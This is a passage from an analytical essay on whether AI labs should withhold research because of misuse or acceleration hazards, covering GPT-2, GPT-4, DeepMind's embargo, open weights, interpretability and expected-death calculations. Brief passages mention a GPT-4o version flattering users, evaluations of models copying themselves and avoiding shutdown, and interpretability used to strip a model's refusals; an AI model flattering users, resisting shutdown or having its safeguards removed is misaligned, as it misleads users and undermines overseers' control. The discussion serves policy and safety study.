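The best data on researchers' own views come from the same autumn. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, run in September and October 2019, of people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people invited, 524 answered. About 80% of the respondents worked in universities, and they tended to be less prominent than the people who didn't answer.

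Zhang and colleagues asked respondents whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", which they defined as a strong norm of discussing the ethics of publishing work that has "some chance of adverse impacts". The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change the outcome, for example by leading them to leave out parts of the work. A majority of 59% supported review, with 20% strongly agreeing and 39% somewhat agreeing.

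"Adverse impacts" could include faster AI progress, but the question didn't mention it. Respondents also rated the importance of 13 challenges in governing AI, such as privacy, surveillance and cyberattacks, but the speed of progress wasn't on the list. The closest challenge was competition between the United States and China, which respondents rated the least important of the 13, at about 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 3. The American public had rated it 2.5 in a survey the year before.

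Zhang and colleagues read the support for review as an interest in addressing the risks of misuse. That is plausible, given the GPT-2 debate at the time. But the question was broader, and nobody asked respondents which adverse impacts they had in mind, so we can't tell from the 59% how many would have wanted a review of the training trick.

Answers to a second question suggest that few would have wanted to withhold it. The question was how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of the methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Someone worried about misuse might also put sharing the description ahead of sharing the model, since an unskilled attacker needs a working model. That order is nearly the reverse of what would help with an acceleration hazard, because the description is the part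 that other developers need.

These answers are now seven years old and predate ChatGPT. They show that support for caution in 2019 went together with a strong norm of publishing methods, but not that researchers had considered acceleration and dismissed it.

### Anthropic and GPT-4 in March 2023

Anthropic stated the acceleration reason more clearly than any other large developer. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defines capabilities research as work that makes AI better at tasks in general, including work that makes language models more efficient. The training trick would clearly qualify. Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish such research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

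Concern about acceleration is a reason to withhold a method from other developers, since sharing it could speed them up. But this concern explains only the decision not to publish. Anthropic also argued that serious safety research needed models close to the frontier, so it intended to build such models and had good reason to use its own findings in them. Using findings secretly in this way avoids advancing the frontier only while the company trails the leader.

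Anthropic seems to have been aware of the problem. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than the publication policy, because a company loses income by delaying a product and very little by keeping its methods secret.

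In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier. After that, withholding its methods could still slow rivals, but it could no longer keep the frontier where it was. The 2023 statement describes a general practice and sets no conditions for ending it. Outsiders would also have trouble telling whether the practice continues or has become ordinary commercial secrecy. Amodei's 2026 call for a slower pace shows that worry about acceleration persists at the top of the company, but it is not a publication policy.

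The line between what Anthropic publishes and what it withholds is also less clear than the categories suggest. *Core views* classes Constitutional AI, a method in which a model helps to supervise its own training, as alignment research. It also cites Constitutional AI as an early example of AI speeding up AI development, because the method reduces the need for human feedback.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the computing power, the dataset and the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." It doesn't explain what the safety implications are.

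Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained them the next day. Vincent reports in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* that Sutskever called safety "not yet as salient a reason" as competition. Sutskever expected that to change because it would one day be quite easy for someone to cause great harm with such models. His safety reason was therefore about misuse, mostly in the future.

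The details OpenAI withheld fit this safety reason poorly. A criminal would have to train a comparable model to benefit from knowing GPT-4's size or training method, and Sutskever said that building GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time. A state programme might manage it, but engineers at rival companies were best able to use the information. The secrecy was therefore much better suited to protecting OpenAI's lead, or to slowing the field, than to stopping misuse.

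OpenAI discussed an "acceleration risk" in the system card, a long account of the model's dangers attached to the report. But it connected that risk with the timing and publicity of the launch, and didn't mention it in the sentence about withheld details.

The report also contains a finding that may have encouraged rivals. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller models. It fitted the curve

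$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c,$$

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. The prediction proved highly accurate. OpenAI published this because it considers forecasts of future capabilities important for safety. But a company deciding whether to pay for a very large training run would also like to know that small, cheap runs can predict part of the result. Other researchers had already published similar curves, so the new information was mainly that they still held at GPT-4's scale.

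Reactions to the secrecy mixed the two reasons further. Jess Whittlestone, who had written with Ovadya about publication norms in 2019, told Vincent she worried about capabilities advancing faster than society could adapt. She thought OpenAI's reasons for withholding the details were good, though neither of Sutskever's reasons concerned speed. She also argued that individual companies shouldn't make such decisions.

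Vincent reports a suggestion that OpenAI had an unstated motive, which was to avoid lawsuits over copyrighted training data. Sutskever replied that training data was technology, and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason it kept the number of parameters secret. He didn't answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

### DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some generative AI papers had a simpler motive, which was to protect its competitive position. The Financial Times first reported the embargo in April 2025, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the opening of the article. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described tougher vetting. Three of the former scientists said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers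 that made Google's Gemini model look worse than others. One current researcher said they couldn't imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer papers today.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such research could enable misuse if it explained how to exploit the weaknesses. A paper showing that Gemini performs worse than a rival poses neither a misuse nor an acceleration hazard, and withholding it mainly deprives customers and safety researchers of a fair comparison.

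A six-month embargo could slow DeepMind's rivals a little, though not Google itself, and it would barely delay milestones more than six months away. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the head of a start-up feared the rules would stifle innovation. Someone worried about acceleration would welcome the slowdown she feared, but both would probably be overestimating the effect of so short a delay.

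The stricter rules may even have spread knowledge by pushing researchers to rival labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites the data company Zeki, whose researchers think the rules made DeepMind less appealing to scientists who want to publish. Of the researchers and engineers who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. They took their experience with them, regardless of what DeepMind had kept unpublished. Pay, low morale and the prospect of valuable shares elsewhere also led people to leave, so it is unclear how many left because of the embargo. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

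The four decisions compare as follows.

| Decision | Reason given | What the company held back | Hazard this could reduce | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Misuse | The larger models, for up to nine months | Misuse by people who couldn't train a copy | Defenders gained time, and OpenAI gained attention |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Acceleration | Most research on capabilities | Acceleration, as long as Anthropic wasn't in the lead | Anthropic, and anyone who benefits from slower progress |
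| GPT-4, 2023 | Competition and safety | Architecture, size, hardware, computing power, data and training method | Acceleration among rivals, and hardly any misuse | Mainly OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, reported in 2025 | Competition, according to its scientists | "Strategic" papers, for six months | Slight acceleration among rivals | Mainly Google |

### Open weights

The dispute over open weights is about models more than findings, but it shows how easily people can respond to a different worry from the one a speaker has in mind. In the GPT-4 interview, Sutskever predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise, because AI would become extremely potent. "Potent" could refer to several dangers, since criminals could use such a model, competing developers could build on it, and a rival country could use it to catch up.

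Misuse and acceleration call for different answers. Kapoor and colleagues' work on marginal risk addresses misuse, because their method starts by identifying the attackers and their resources. A finding that an open model adds little to what attackers already have is a good reply to someone worried about misuse. It doesn't address acceleration, because no step in the method would detect an effect on the pace of AI development.

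It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a model is safe to release because it won't speed up the leading developers. In early 2026, open models trailed the leading closed ones by four months on average. The leading company can learn very little from a model that far behind, so releasing it may hardly affect the frontier. But the same model can still be more useful to a petty thief than any tool available before it.

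Concern about China adds a third question, which is who leads. When a Chinese company such as Moonshot releases a strong open model, defenders of open weights can reasonably argue that withholding a similar American model would prevent little misuse, because attackers can download the Chinese one. But the release doesn't reassure people worried about the pace of AI development, because it shows that rivals are close behind, which gives both sides reason to hurry.

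Three imaginary releases by an American company show that the answers can vary independently.

| Release | Extra help for attackers | Effect on the frontier | Help for Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model no better than an existing Chinese open model | Hardly any | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| Weights of a model three months ahead of every other open model | About three months of earlier access | Small, unless the leaders respond to closer rivals | Considerable, since they can train their own models on its outputs |
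| A better training method, without weights | Hardly any at first | As much as the method is worth | Considerable, if they have enough chips |

A government that restricted the second release to hinder criminals, but allowed the third because it contained no dangerous model, would be consistent if misuse was its only concern. If it also worried about pace, the third release should have concerned it more.

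Supporters of openness sometimes make a good argument for informing evaluators, which is a narrower step than opening the weights. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained to Vincent that without knowing GPT-4's training data, people couldn't tell where the model would fail. William Falcon, who created a popular open-source tool, asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes. Sutskever accepted that more people studying the models would help, and pointed out that OpenAI gave access to certain academic and research institutions. A company could inform evaluators without publishing its training methods or weights.

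### What the confusion costs

Vague reasons for withholding research make it easier to present commercial secrecy as a safety measure. The law professor Rebecca Crootof called this "the pretext problem" during the GPT-2 debate. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), she warns that an organisation may overstate risks to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. Some commentators had already accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's dangers to attract attention.

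Her remedy is to make the reasons public. A company can withhold a system but still describe what the system can do and why it is dangerous. Outsiders can then weigh the danger against the commercial benefit and criticise a reason that doesn't "pass the laugh test". OpenAI largely did this with GPT-2. It published samples of the model's text and a list of the uses it feared, and later reported how much misuse it had found. People could dispute the decision because they knew the reasons for it. The GPT-4 report mentioned "safety implications" without giving comparable detail.

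This remedy works less well for acceleration. Outsiders can't check how much an unpublished method would speed up the field, and a company has an incentive to exaggerate, because saying its secret is too powerful to share also advertises the company. What the company gave up is more revealing, since delaying a product or declining to use a method costs money, while keeping a method secret and using it usually makes money.

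Crootof also wanted researchers to consider more than misuse, and noted that OpenAI had concentrated on misuse and bias. Her ten proposed factors include the source, size, likelihood and timing of a harm, and whether it would last. They also include "structural risks", such as damage to the stability of nuclear deterrence, and this category could cover some effects of faster progress. But none of the factors is whether publication would make AI advance sooner, and she describes openness as a norm that lets the entire field advance.

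The second problem is that a rebuttal of one reason can seem to refute both. In 2019, OpenAI monitored GPT-2 for misuse and found hardly any. This was good evidence that the fear of misuse had been too strong, at least for unskilled attackers and until then, but it didn't show whether publishing the paper had led other companies to build larger language models sooner. People who remember GPT-2 only as a false alarm may also dismiss the worry about acceleration, which the episode didn't test.

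The companies' best defence is that several reasons can together justify a cautious policy even if none is sufficient alone. Suppose that withholding a finding deprives other researchers of 5 units of benefit, and prevents 3 units of harm from misuse and 3 from acceleration. Neither reason alone outweighs the lost benefit, but together they do. So a critic who shows that preventing misuse doesn't by itself justify the policy hasn't refuted it. People also often agree on a decision for different reasons, and a review panel that insisted on a single rationale might never decide anything.

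The defence works only if the restraint reduces both harms. There was little case that GPT-2's staged release limited acceleration, because the paper was already public, or that the secrecy about GPT-4 limited misuse. In such cases, citing the second reason does not strengthen the justification.

The two reasons can also stop applying at different times. If defenders finish a patch after a year, the 3 units of harm from misuse disappear, and the 3 from acceleration no longer outweigh the 5 units lost by withholding, so the team should publish. A team that had recorded only "safety" as its reason might not notice the change, because it's hard to tell when such a vaguely described danger has ended.

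Profit should be counted separately from safety as a reason to withhold findings. OpenAI planned to show further details of GPT-4 to outside experts, who would advise it on how to weigh "the competitive and safety considerations" against the scientific value of openness. That wording groups the company's commercial interest with public safety. OpenAI may reasonably consider its own profits when it decides what to publish, but nobody else has a reason to add them to the harm that withholding prevents.

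## What if a finding carries both hazards?

Unlike the fraud method and the training trick, many real findings could both help an attacker and speed up AI development. A team with such a finding can sometimes publish some parts of the paper and withhold others, choosing among the result, the method, the code and the trained model's parameters. This works if attackers and AI developers need different parts, but not if both can use the same sentence.

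### A cheaper way to train and run models

*Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes a technique that the Chinese company Moonshot published earlier in 2026. Each layer of a network learns to draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this technique needed 20% less training compute to match a standard one. That is a compute multiplier of 1.25, which would bring each level of AI capability forward by at most 30 days if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year.

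The same technique makes existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce. Suppose a model as capable as today's best costs $100 million to train, an attacker can spend $1 million, and better methods and cheaper chips together cut the cost to a quarter every year. The attacker then has to wait

$$T = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 4} = 3.3 \text{ years}.$$

The technique shortens that wait by ln 1.25/ln 4 = 0.16 years, or 59 days. This is about twice the shift at the frontier, because the leading companies' budgets keep growing and the attacker's doesn't.

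So the paper can speed up the leading companies at their next training run, but it helps this attacker only three years later, by which time someone else will probably have published the same technique. If so, the date when this attacker can act doesn't move at all, as with an AI milestone, because the attacker is waiting for a price to fall.

Few attackers would train a model when they can download one, so savings in running costs may reach them much sooner than savings in training costs. In standard attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, and the memory this takes (the cache) grows with the length of the text. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size instead. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combined the two. With the same training recipe, its model outperformed one that used only standard attention. It also needed up to 75% less cache, and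 generated text up to six times as fast when working with a million tokens.

An attacker who rents machines to run AI agents could, at best, make six times as many attempts for the same money. A fraudster would gain much less, because phone scams use far fewer than a million tokens, but someone searching a large program for security flaws might gain a lot. This harm starts as soon as the attacker has the model, and rediscovery of the finding doesn't undo it.

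Zhang and colleagues released the method, the code that runs it efficiently and the trained models. As with GPT-2, unskilled attackers need the trained model, but other developers need only the method. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a team replaced an older linear layer in its own models with the new one. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, this raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points and scores on a version of MMLU-Pro by 5. Withholding the trained models would therefore have hindered unskilled attackers without keeping the architecture from other researchers.

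It wouldn't have slowed those developers, though, and no finer split would have slowed them without also hurting everyone else. The older layer applies one rate of forgetting to each attention head, and the new one applies a separate rate to each row of its memory. A skilled engineer or a university group that wants to save money could start work from that sentence. Leaving out the code would probably delay the university group longer than the engineer.

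### A measurement of dangerous capability

Some tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a network without help. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) argues that developers must be able to identify such abilities. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The funder Open Philanthropy points out that commitments to act once a model reaches a given ability depend on accurate tests.

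Publishing a measurement can also reveal a method. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes describes testing whether a language model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Her team first wrote a small amount of code that turned the model into an agent that could carry out actions such as running programs. Publishing that code would let others check the result but also show them how to build the agent. In *Expert Survey* (2025), one respondent worried that research on forecasting AI capabilities could enable dual-use advances that offset its safety benefits.

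Paul Christiano, who had helped start ARC Evals, the group behind early tests of this kind, made the fullest argument for sharing such measurements in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He defended publishing tasks, results and descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses, as well as small improvements in agent design when they are hard to separate from the results. He argued that developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions, and that governments respond mainly to what AI can do. He thought a realistic increase in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and made a "wild guess" that the benefits were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration.

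He thought those costs were small partly because people outside the field learn the most from published measurements. Engineers who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what they can do. He also expected faster progress now to mean slower progress later, since developers would use up the easy improvements before AI became dangerous. Suppose that speeding AI up by one day now gives back *r* days later, and that a later day is worth *w* times as much as one now. The net value, in present days, is

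$$V = rw - 1.$$

For work on agents, Christiano guessed that *r* was 0.5, and was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He put *w* at about 2 for technical safety work and expected it to be higher for policy. With *r* at 0.5 and *w* at 2, *V* is zero. Nobody has measured either number. If *r* is 0, each day of acceleration is a net loss of one day. If *r* is 0.9 and *w* is 2, each day is a net gain of 0.8 days.

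Christiano also thought that agents were a fairly safe way to build powerful AI, because they work through steps that people can read. One critic replied that companies would soon train agents on whole tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to audit. The critic seems to have been right about the direction of training, since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 both owe much of their ability to large-scale reinforcement learning. But the critic still favoured sharing measurements, so the case for sharing doesn't depend on settling this disagreement.

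Other replies concerned how to share findings. One person worried that companies would compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best performance on each task across all the models. ARC Evals had already done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. It had also left out transcripts and details of its agents, though Christiano thought it should eventually share more. Another feared that secrecy would leave safety researchers unaware of developments that capabilities researchers were discussing freely.

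The people consulted about funding such work mostly agreed with Christiano. In September 2023, a grant-maker who wanted to fund better measurements asked 47 senior people working on existential risk from AI whether this would do more good than harm. She wanted to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. But the survey wasn't anonymous, and she had influence over funding in the field, which may have discouraged objections.

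Christiano's ratio of 5 to 10 compares the benefits with the harm from acceleration. He focused on the risk of AI takeover and didn't estimate how much a measurement might help a criminal. For some tests, helping criminals is the more serious risk. Suppose a team tests whether a model can carry out the phone fraud. Different parts of its report would have quite different readers.

| Part of the report | Use to banks and governments | Use to thieves | Use to AI developers |
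|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Shows how urgent the problem is | Suggests that the method is worth trying | Little |
| Recordings of successful calls | Help to build detectors | Provide tested scripts | Little |
| Code for the agent | Lets experts check the result | Provides a working tool | May contain a better agent design |
| The reason most calls fail | Shows how much protection remains | Shows what to fix | Shows what to improve |

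The team could publish the success rate, give the recordings to banks, and let a few evaluators check the code. The reason the model fails is harder to handle. Suppose it usually fails because it forgets what the victim said ten minutes earlier, and adding a simple memory raises its success rate from 10% to 60%. Regulators need to know this, because the 10% alone would falsely reassure them. But publishing it would also show thieves what to add and developers how to improve their agents. The team could tell regulators privately, or publish only the 60% without explaining how the model reached it, though thieves and developers would then still learn that some improvement works.

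### Hungry Hungry Hippos

Interpretability research can speed up AI development when understanding a model better leads to a better design. The standard example began with induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, it helps the model predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears.

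Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, investigated why state space models were worse than transformers at language. A state space model (SSM) reads a text in sequence and carries a memory of fixed size, so it can handle long texts with little computation. The team gave small models two artificial tasks that the Anthropic researchers had argued underlie much of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. In one, the model had to recall what had followed a special symbol. In the other, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and had to answer "2" when it saw "a" again.

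The existing SSMs did badly, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer, H3, that supplied what was missing:

$$\text{output} = Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\left(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\right).$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformed copies of the input, and ⊙ means multiplying them element by element. The shift memory keeps the most recent tokens, so the layer can detect that "2" came just after "a". The diagonal memory stores the "2" for the rest of the text. Multiplying by *Q* retrieves it when "a" appears again.

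They also trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Design | Special-symbol task | Pairs task | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older SSM) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older SSM) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
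| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap between the better of the older SSMs and the transformer. But when H3 and that older SSM each had two ordinary attention layers, H3 was only 0.2 points better. The interpretability finding therefore made much less difference to the hybrid, the most successful version. Much of the new models' speed also came from a separate algorithm that made better use of the hardware.

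Splitting the Anthropic paper would have done little to prevent this. Fu and colleagues used its claim about which tasks matter, and anyone could turn that claim into a small test without Anthropic's code or models. The same claim makes induction heads interesting to people studying how a transformer learns from its prompt.

### The dispute over publishing interpretability research

H3 worried some people in AI safety. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the paper, argued that H3 made the downsides of publishing more serious, although it would probably not shorten timelines much. According to a comment on the post, the same worry had helped prompt an earlier article by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan on when to publish interpretability work.

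Hobbhahn and Chan thought there was no general answer. Interpretability research can improve AI systems directly, suggest improvements to other people, or give engineers tools to test ideas faster. They considered fundamental insights the riskiest, because these could change architectures or training. Methods for detecting what a model has learned seemed safer to them, and further examples of known mechanisms safer still. They suggested showing the riskiest work first to a small trusted circle, much like Soares's network, and publishing the rest widely.

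One critic thought that nobody could sort the findings this way. He argued that interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it was still too weak to do much for safety either. If researchers could read a network well enough to write the same program by hand, they would also know how to improve it. He called it "all one tech tree", as quantum mechanics leads to both reactors and bombs. He also thought people may not learn which findings were dangerous until years after publication.

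A reply on the other side was that so few people work on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publication helps safety more. This is a claim about proportions. Suppose safety researchers need *Y*ₛ years at their present pace and dangerous AI is *Y*ₐ years away. If publication speeds up safety by a fraction *a* and AI by a fraction *b*, the ratio of the two times becomes

$$\frac{Y_s}{Y_a} \times \frac{1+b}{1+a}.$$

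The ratio of safety's time to AI's time falls, which favours safety, only if *a*, the percentage gain for safety, is greater than *b*, the percentage gain for AI. Suppose safety needs 12 years and AI needs 10. A 5% gain for safety and a 0.1% gain for AI change the times to 11.4 and just under 10 years, while a 5% gain for both changes them to 11.4 and 9.5. Safety still finishes second in both cases, but the ratio falls only in the first.

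A commenter on the H3 case study also used the safety field's small size as an argument for secrecy, pointing out that more people are looking for ways to improve models, and that their task is easier, so they will put most findings to use first. But as another commenter replied, one more way to improve models may not help when there are already many, whereas one workable approach to a hard safety problem could be very valuable. So *a* can be greater than *b* even if most readers work on capabilities. The tech-tree argument is strongest for deep insights, where *b* might also be large.

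Several people thought these questions mattered less than the choice of research. One suggested studying models' values instead of how networks work in general, since findings about values would mostly be useful for alignment. Another feared barriers to sharing would damage a young field, and told beginners not to worry because a first project is very unlikely to have any effect.

### What happened after 2023

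The H3 case study predicted that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. H3 didn't, but related architectures have done much better than predicted. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H among released models that mix linear attention with a smaller number of ordinary attention layers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and that 69 of its 93 layers use the linear attention from *Kimi Linear*. According to the article on K3, it beat every other open-weight model in independent tests and trailed only the top few proprietary models on most benchmarks.

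It is unclear how much the discovery of induction heads contributed to this success. The tests spread quickly. *Mamba* (2023) tried a new SSM on an induction-heads task, and the model solved it perfectly. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) still treats poor recall as the main defect that hybrids are meant to fix. But linear attention is older than H3, and Fu and colleagues took part of H3's design from it. Ordinary tests would also have revealed the poor recall eventually. The finding probably helped designers see what was missing, and may have saved them some time.

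Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits research on induction heads with improving state space models and says one could make a very long list of similar improvements. He finds no comparable success in safety. For example, when a version of GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals helped to explain or fix the problem.

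A typical interpretability paper may not speed up AI. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that most citations of such papers don't credit them with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. The paper also mentions a safety use, Anthropic's analysis of Claude's internal activity during an audit. This evidence fits Hobbhahn and Chan's expectation that a few papers would account for most of the effect, good or bad. A run of harmless publications is therefore weak evidence that the next fundamental insight will be harmless.

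The tech-tree argument hasn't been fully tested, because nobody can yet rewrite a large model by hand. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team gave up its ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models for more practical safety work. But some researchers now want their work to improve models. The company Goodfire says its research aims to "intentionally design" advanced AI, and Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability could speed up progress by narrowing down which architectures are worth trying.

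Interpretability can also create a misuse hazard. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that people could use its tools to remove a model's safety mechanisms. Suppose a team finds the internal signal that makes an open model refuse to help with fraud. It could publish that one signal controls the refusals, tell the developer where it is, and withhold the location and code from everyone else. Withholding them would stop people who can only run a finished tool, but a skilled attacker with the model's weights could search for the signal independently, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded.

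There is less to withhold when a finding is about how a model works in general. *Who Asks, Who Answers* reports that in hybrid models, the linear layers construct the query that ordinary attention uses to retrieve information. A safety researcher can use this to trace where an answer came from. The paper adds that a designer who knows what the linear layers contribute can work out which of them to remove or redesign without breaking retrieval. Withholding the code would make the claim harder to check, but a designer could still act on it.

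## How can expected casualties be weighed against earlier advanced AI?

If a team can't separate the part of a finding that helps attackers from the part that speeds up AI, it has to judge which danger is greater. A review board that has time to hold back only one of two papers has to make the same judgment. One way to compare the dangers is to express both in the same unit, such as expected deaths.

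*An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* (Douglas, 2013) applies this method to a scientist who might learn how to make an influenza virus spread through the air. Suppose the knowledge has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 people, and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000. The expected number of lives saved is 0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500, so she shouldn't start the project. If someone else might make the discovery anyway, she has to compare the expected outcomes with and without her project.

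### Forty deaths against one day

The attack from the discussion of rediscovery leads to 40 expected deaths if a team publishes it four years before anyone else would. This can be weighed against a finding that brings advanced AI forward by one day. When effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a 0.7% saving in compute is enough to do that. The training trick's two-week gain also shrank to about one day after rediscovery in the case where the field was moving 10% faster by then.

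The expected harm from losing a day of delay depends on *v*, the value of a month of delay, measured here by how much it lowers the probability of a catastrophe. If *v* is 0.1 percentage points and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a month of delay saves 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected lives, and a day saves a thirtieth of that, or about 267,000. If *v* is 0.001 percentage points, a month saves 80,000 and a day about 2,700.

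Earlier AI might also save lives. If it could prevent a tenth of the 170,000 or so deaths a day that Bostrom counts, its arrival a day sooner would save 17,000 people. The net cost of the finding is therefore

$$\text{net deaths} = \frac{N v}{30} - f D,$$

where *N* is the number of people at risk, *D* is the number who die each day and *f* is the share of those deaths that AI would prevent. With *v* at 0.1 points, publishing costs about 250,000 expected lives. With *v* at 0.001 points, it saves about 14,000. The sign changes at

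$$v^* = \frac{30 f D}{N} = \frac{30 \times 0.1 \times 170{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000064,$$

or 0.0064 percentage points a month, which is about one chance in 16,000.

The population and mortality figures are sound. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page with data up to 2025, gives 63 million deaths for 2025, or about 172,600 a day, in a population of around 8.2 billion. With these numbers, the break-even point is 0.0063.

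Put more simply, the formula's break-even point is the percentage of humanity that dies each month, about 0.064%, multiplied by the share of deaths that AI would prevent. That share is much less certain than the death rate. In Bostrom's main case, people could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40, which implies that AI would prevent about 97% of deaths. He also considers a case in which they gain only 20 years, which implies that AI would prevent a third of deaths.

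| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Lives saved by arriving a day sooner | Break-even value of a month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,700 | 0.0006 |
| 10% | 17,000 | 0.0064 |
| 33% (Bostrom's modest case) | 57,000 | 0.021 |
| 97% (Bostrom's main case) | 165,000 | 0.062 |

Bostrom's basic timing model would put the break-even point higher still, at about 0.2 points, because it applies the same constant death rate to everyone. If people have 40 years left on average, that rate is one in 40 a year, which would mean nearly 550,000 deaths a day among 8 billion people, over three times the real number. The world's population is young, so fewer people die now than the model implies, and more will die later.

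Other adjustments lower the break-even point. People get the benefit only if AI doesn't cause a catastrophe, so a 20% risk reduces the 17,000 to 13,600. Counting deaths also ignores how much life each person loses. If the people whom AI saves would gain ten years each, and everyone would lose 40 in a catastrophe, the break-even point falls to a quarter of its original value, or 0.0016 points. A less deadly catastrophe raises the break-even point. If it killed one person in ten, a month of delay would have to lower its probability by 0.064 points to be worthwhile.

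### Published guesses

Few people have put numbers on this. In a comment on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a 2023 forum post by Hobbhahn and Chan, one reader guessed that publishing norms like those in the post could change the speed of AI progress by around 10%. The commenter guessed that this might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%, depending on how dangerous one thinks AI is, but also thought it reasonable to believe that such norms don't matter at all.

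Turning this guess into a value per month requires an assumed date for advanced AI. If advanced AI is ten years away, 10% slower progress would delay it by about 12 months. If the percentages mean percentage points, each month is then worth between 0.008 and 0.08 points. If advanced AI is five years away, each month is worth twice as much.

Gan's model of racing companies gives a much higher value, but in cumulative hazard *H* and not in probability *P*. For a small change,

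$$\Delta P = (1 - P)\,\Delta H.$$

If the full-speed risk is 75%, Gan's 8.3% becomes 0.25 × 8.3 = 2.1 percentage points. If the risk is 25%, the 1.7% becomes 0.75 × 1.7 = 1.3 points. The hazard values differ by a factor of five, but the resulting probabilities differ by a factor of less than two.

| Value of a month | Percentage points | Expected deaths from losing one day | After subtracting 17,000 lives saved |
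|---|---|---|---|
| Low illustration | 0.001 | 2,700 | −14,300 |
| Forum guess, low end | 0.008 | 22,000 | 5,000 |
| Forum guess, high end | 0.08 | 222,000 | 205,000 |
| High illustration | 0.1 | 267,000 | 250,000 |
| Gan, 25% risk at full speed | 1.3 | 3.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Gan, 75% risk at full speed | 2.1 | 5.5 million | 5.5 million |

The guesses differ by a factor of about 250. All of them exceed the break-even point of 0.0064, but if AI would prevent a third of all deaths, the break-even point is higher and the forum's low end no longer exceeds it. People who write down such numbers tend to worry about AI catastrophes, so the table isn't a fair sample of opinion.

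Gan's rows probably overstate the harm from an ordinary paper. They apply to time lost during takeoff, not before it, and the catastrophe Gan describes might not kill everyone. Both rows also assume a high risk, whereas Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that report medians of 5 to 10%.

### Fourteen seconds

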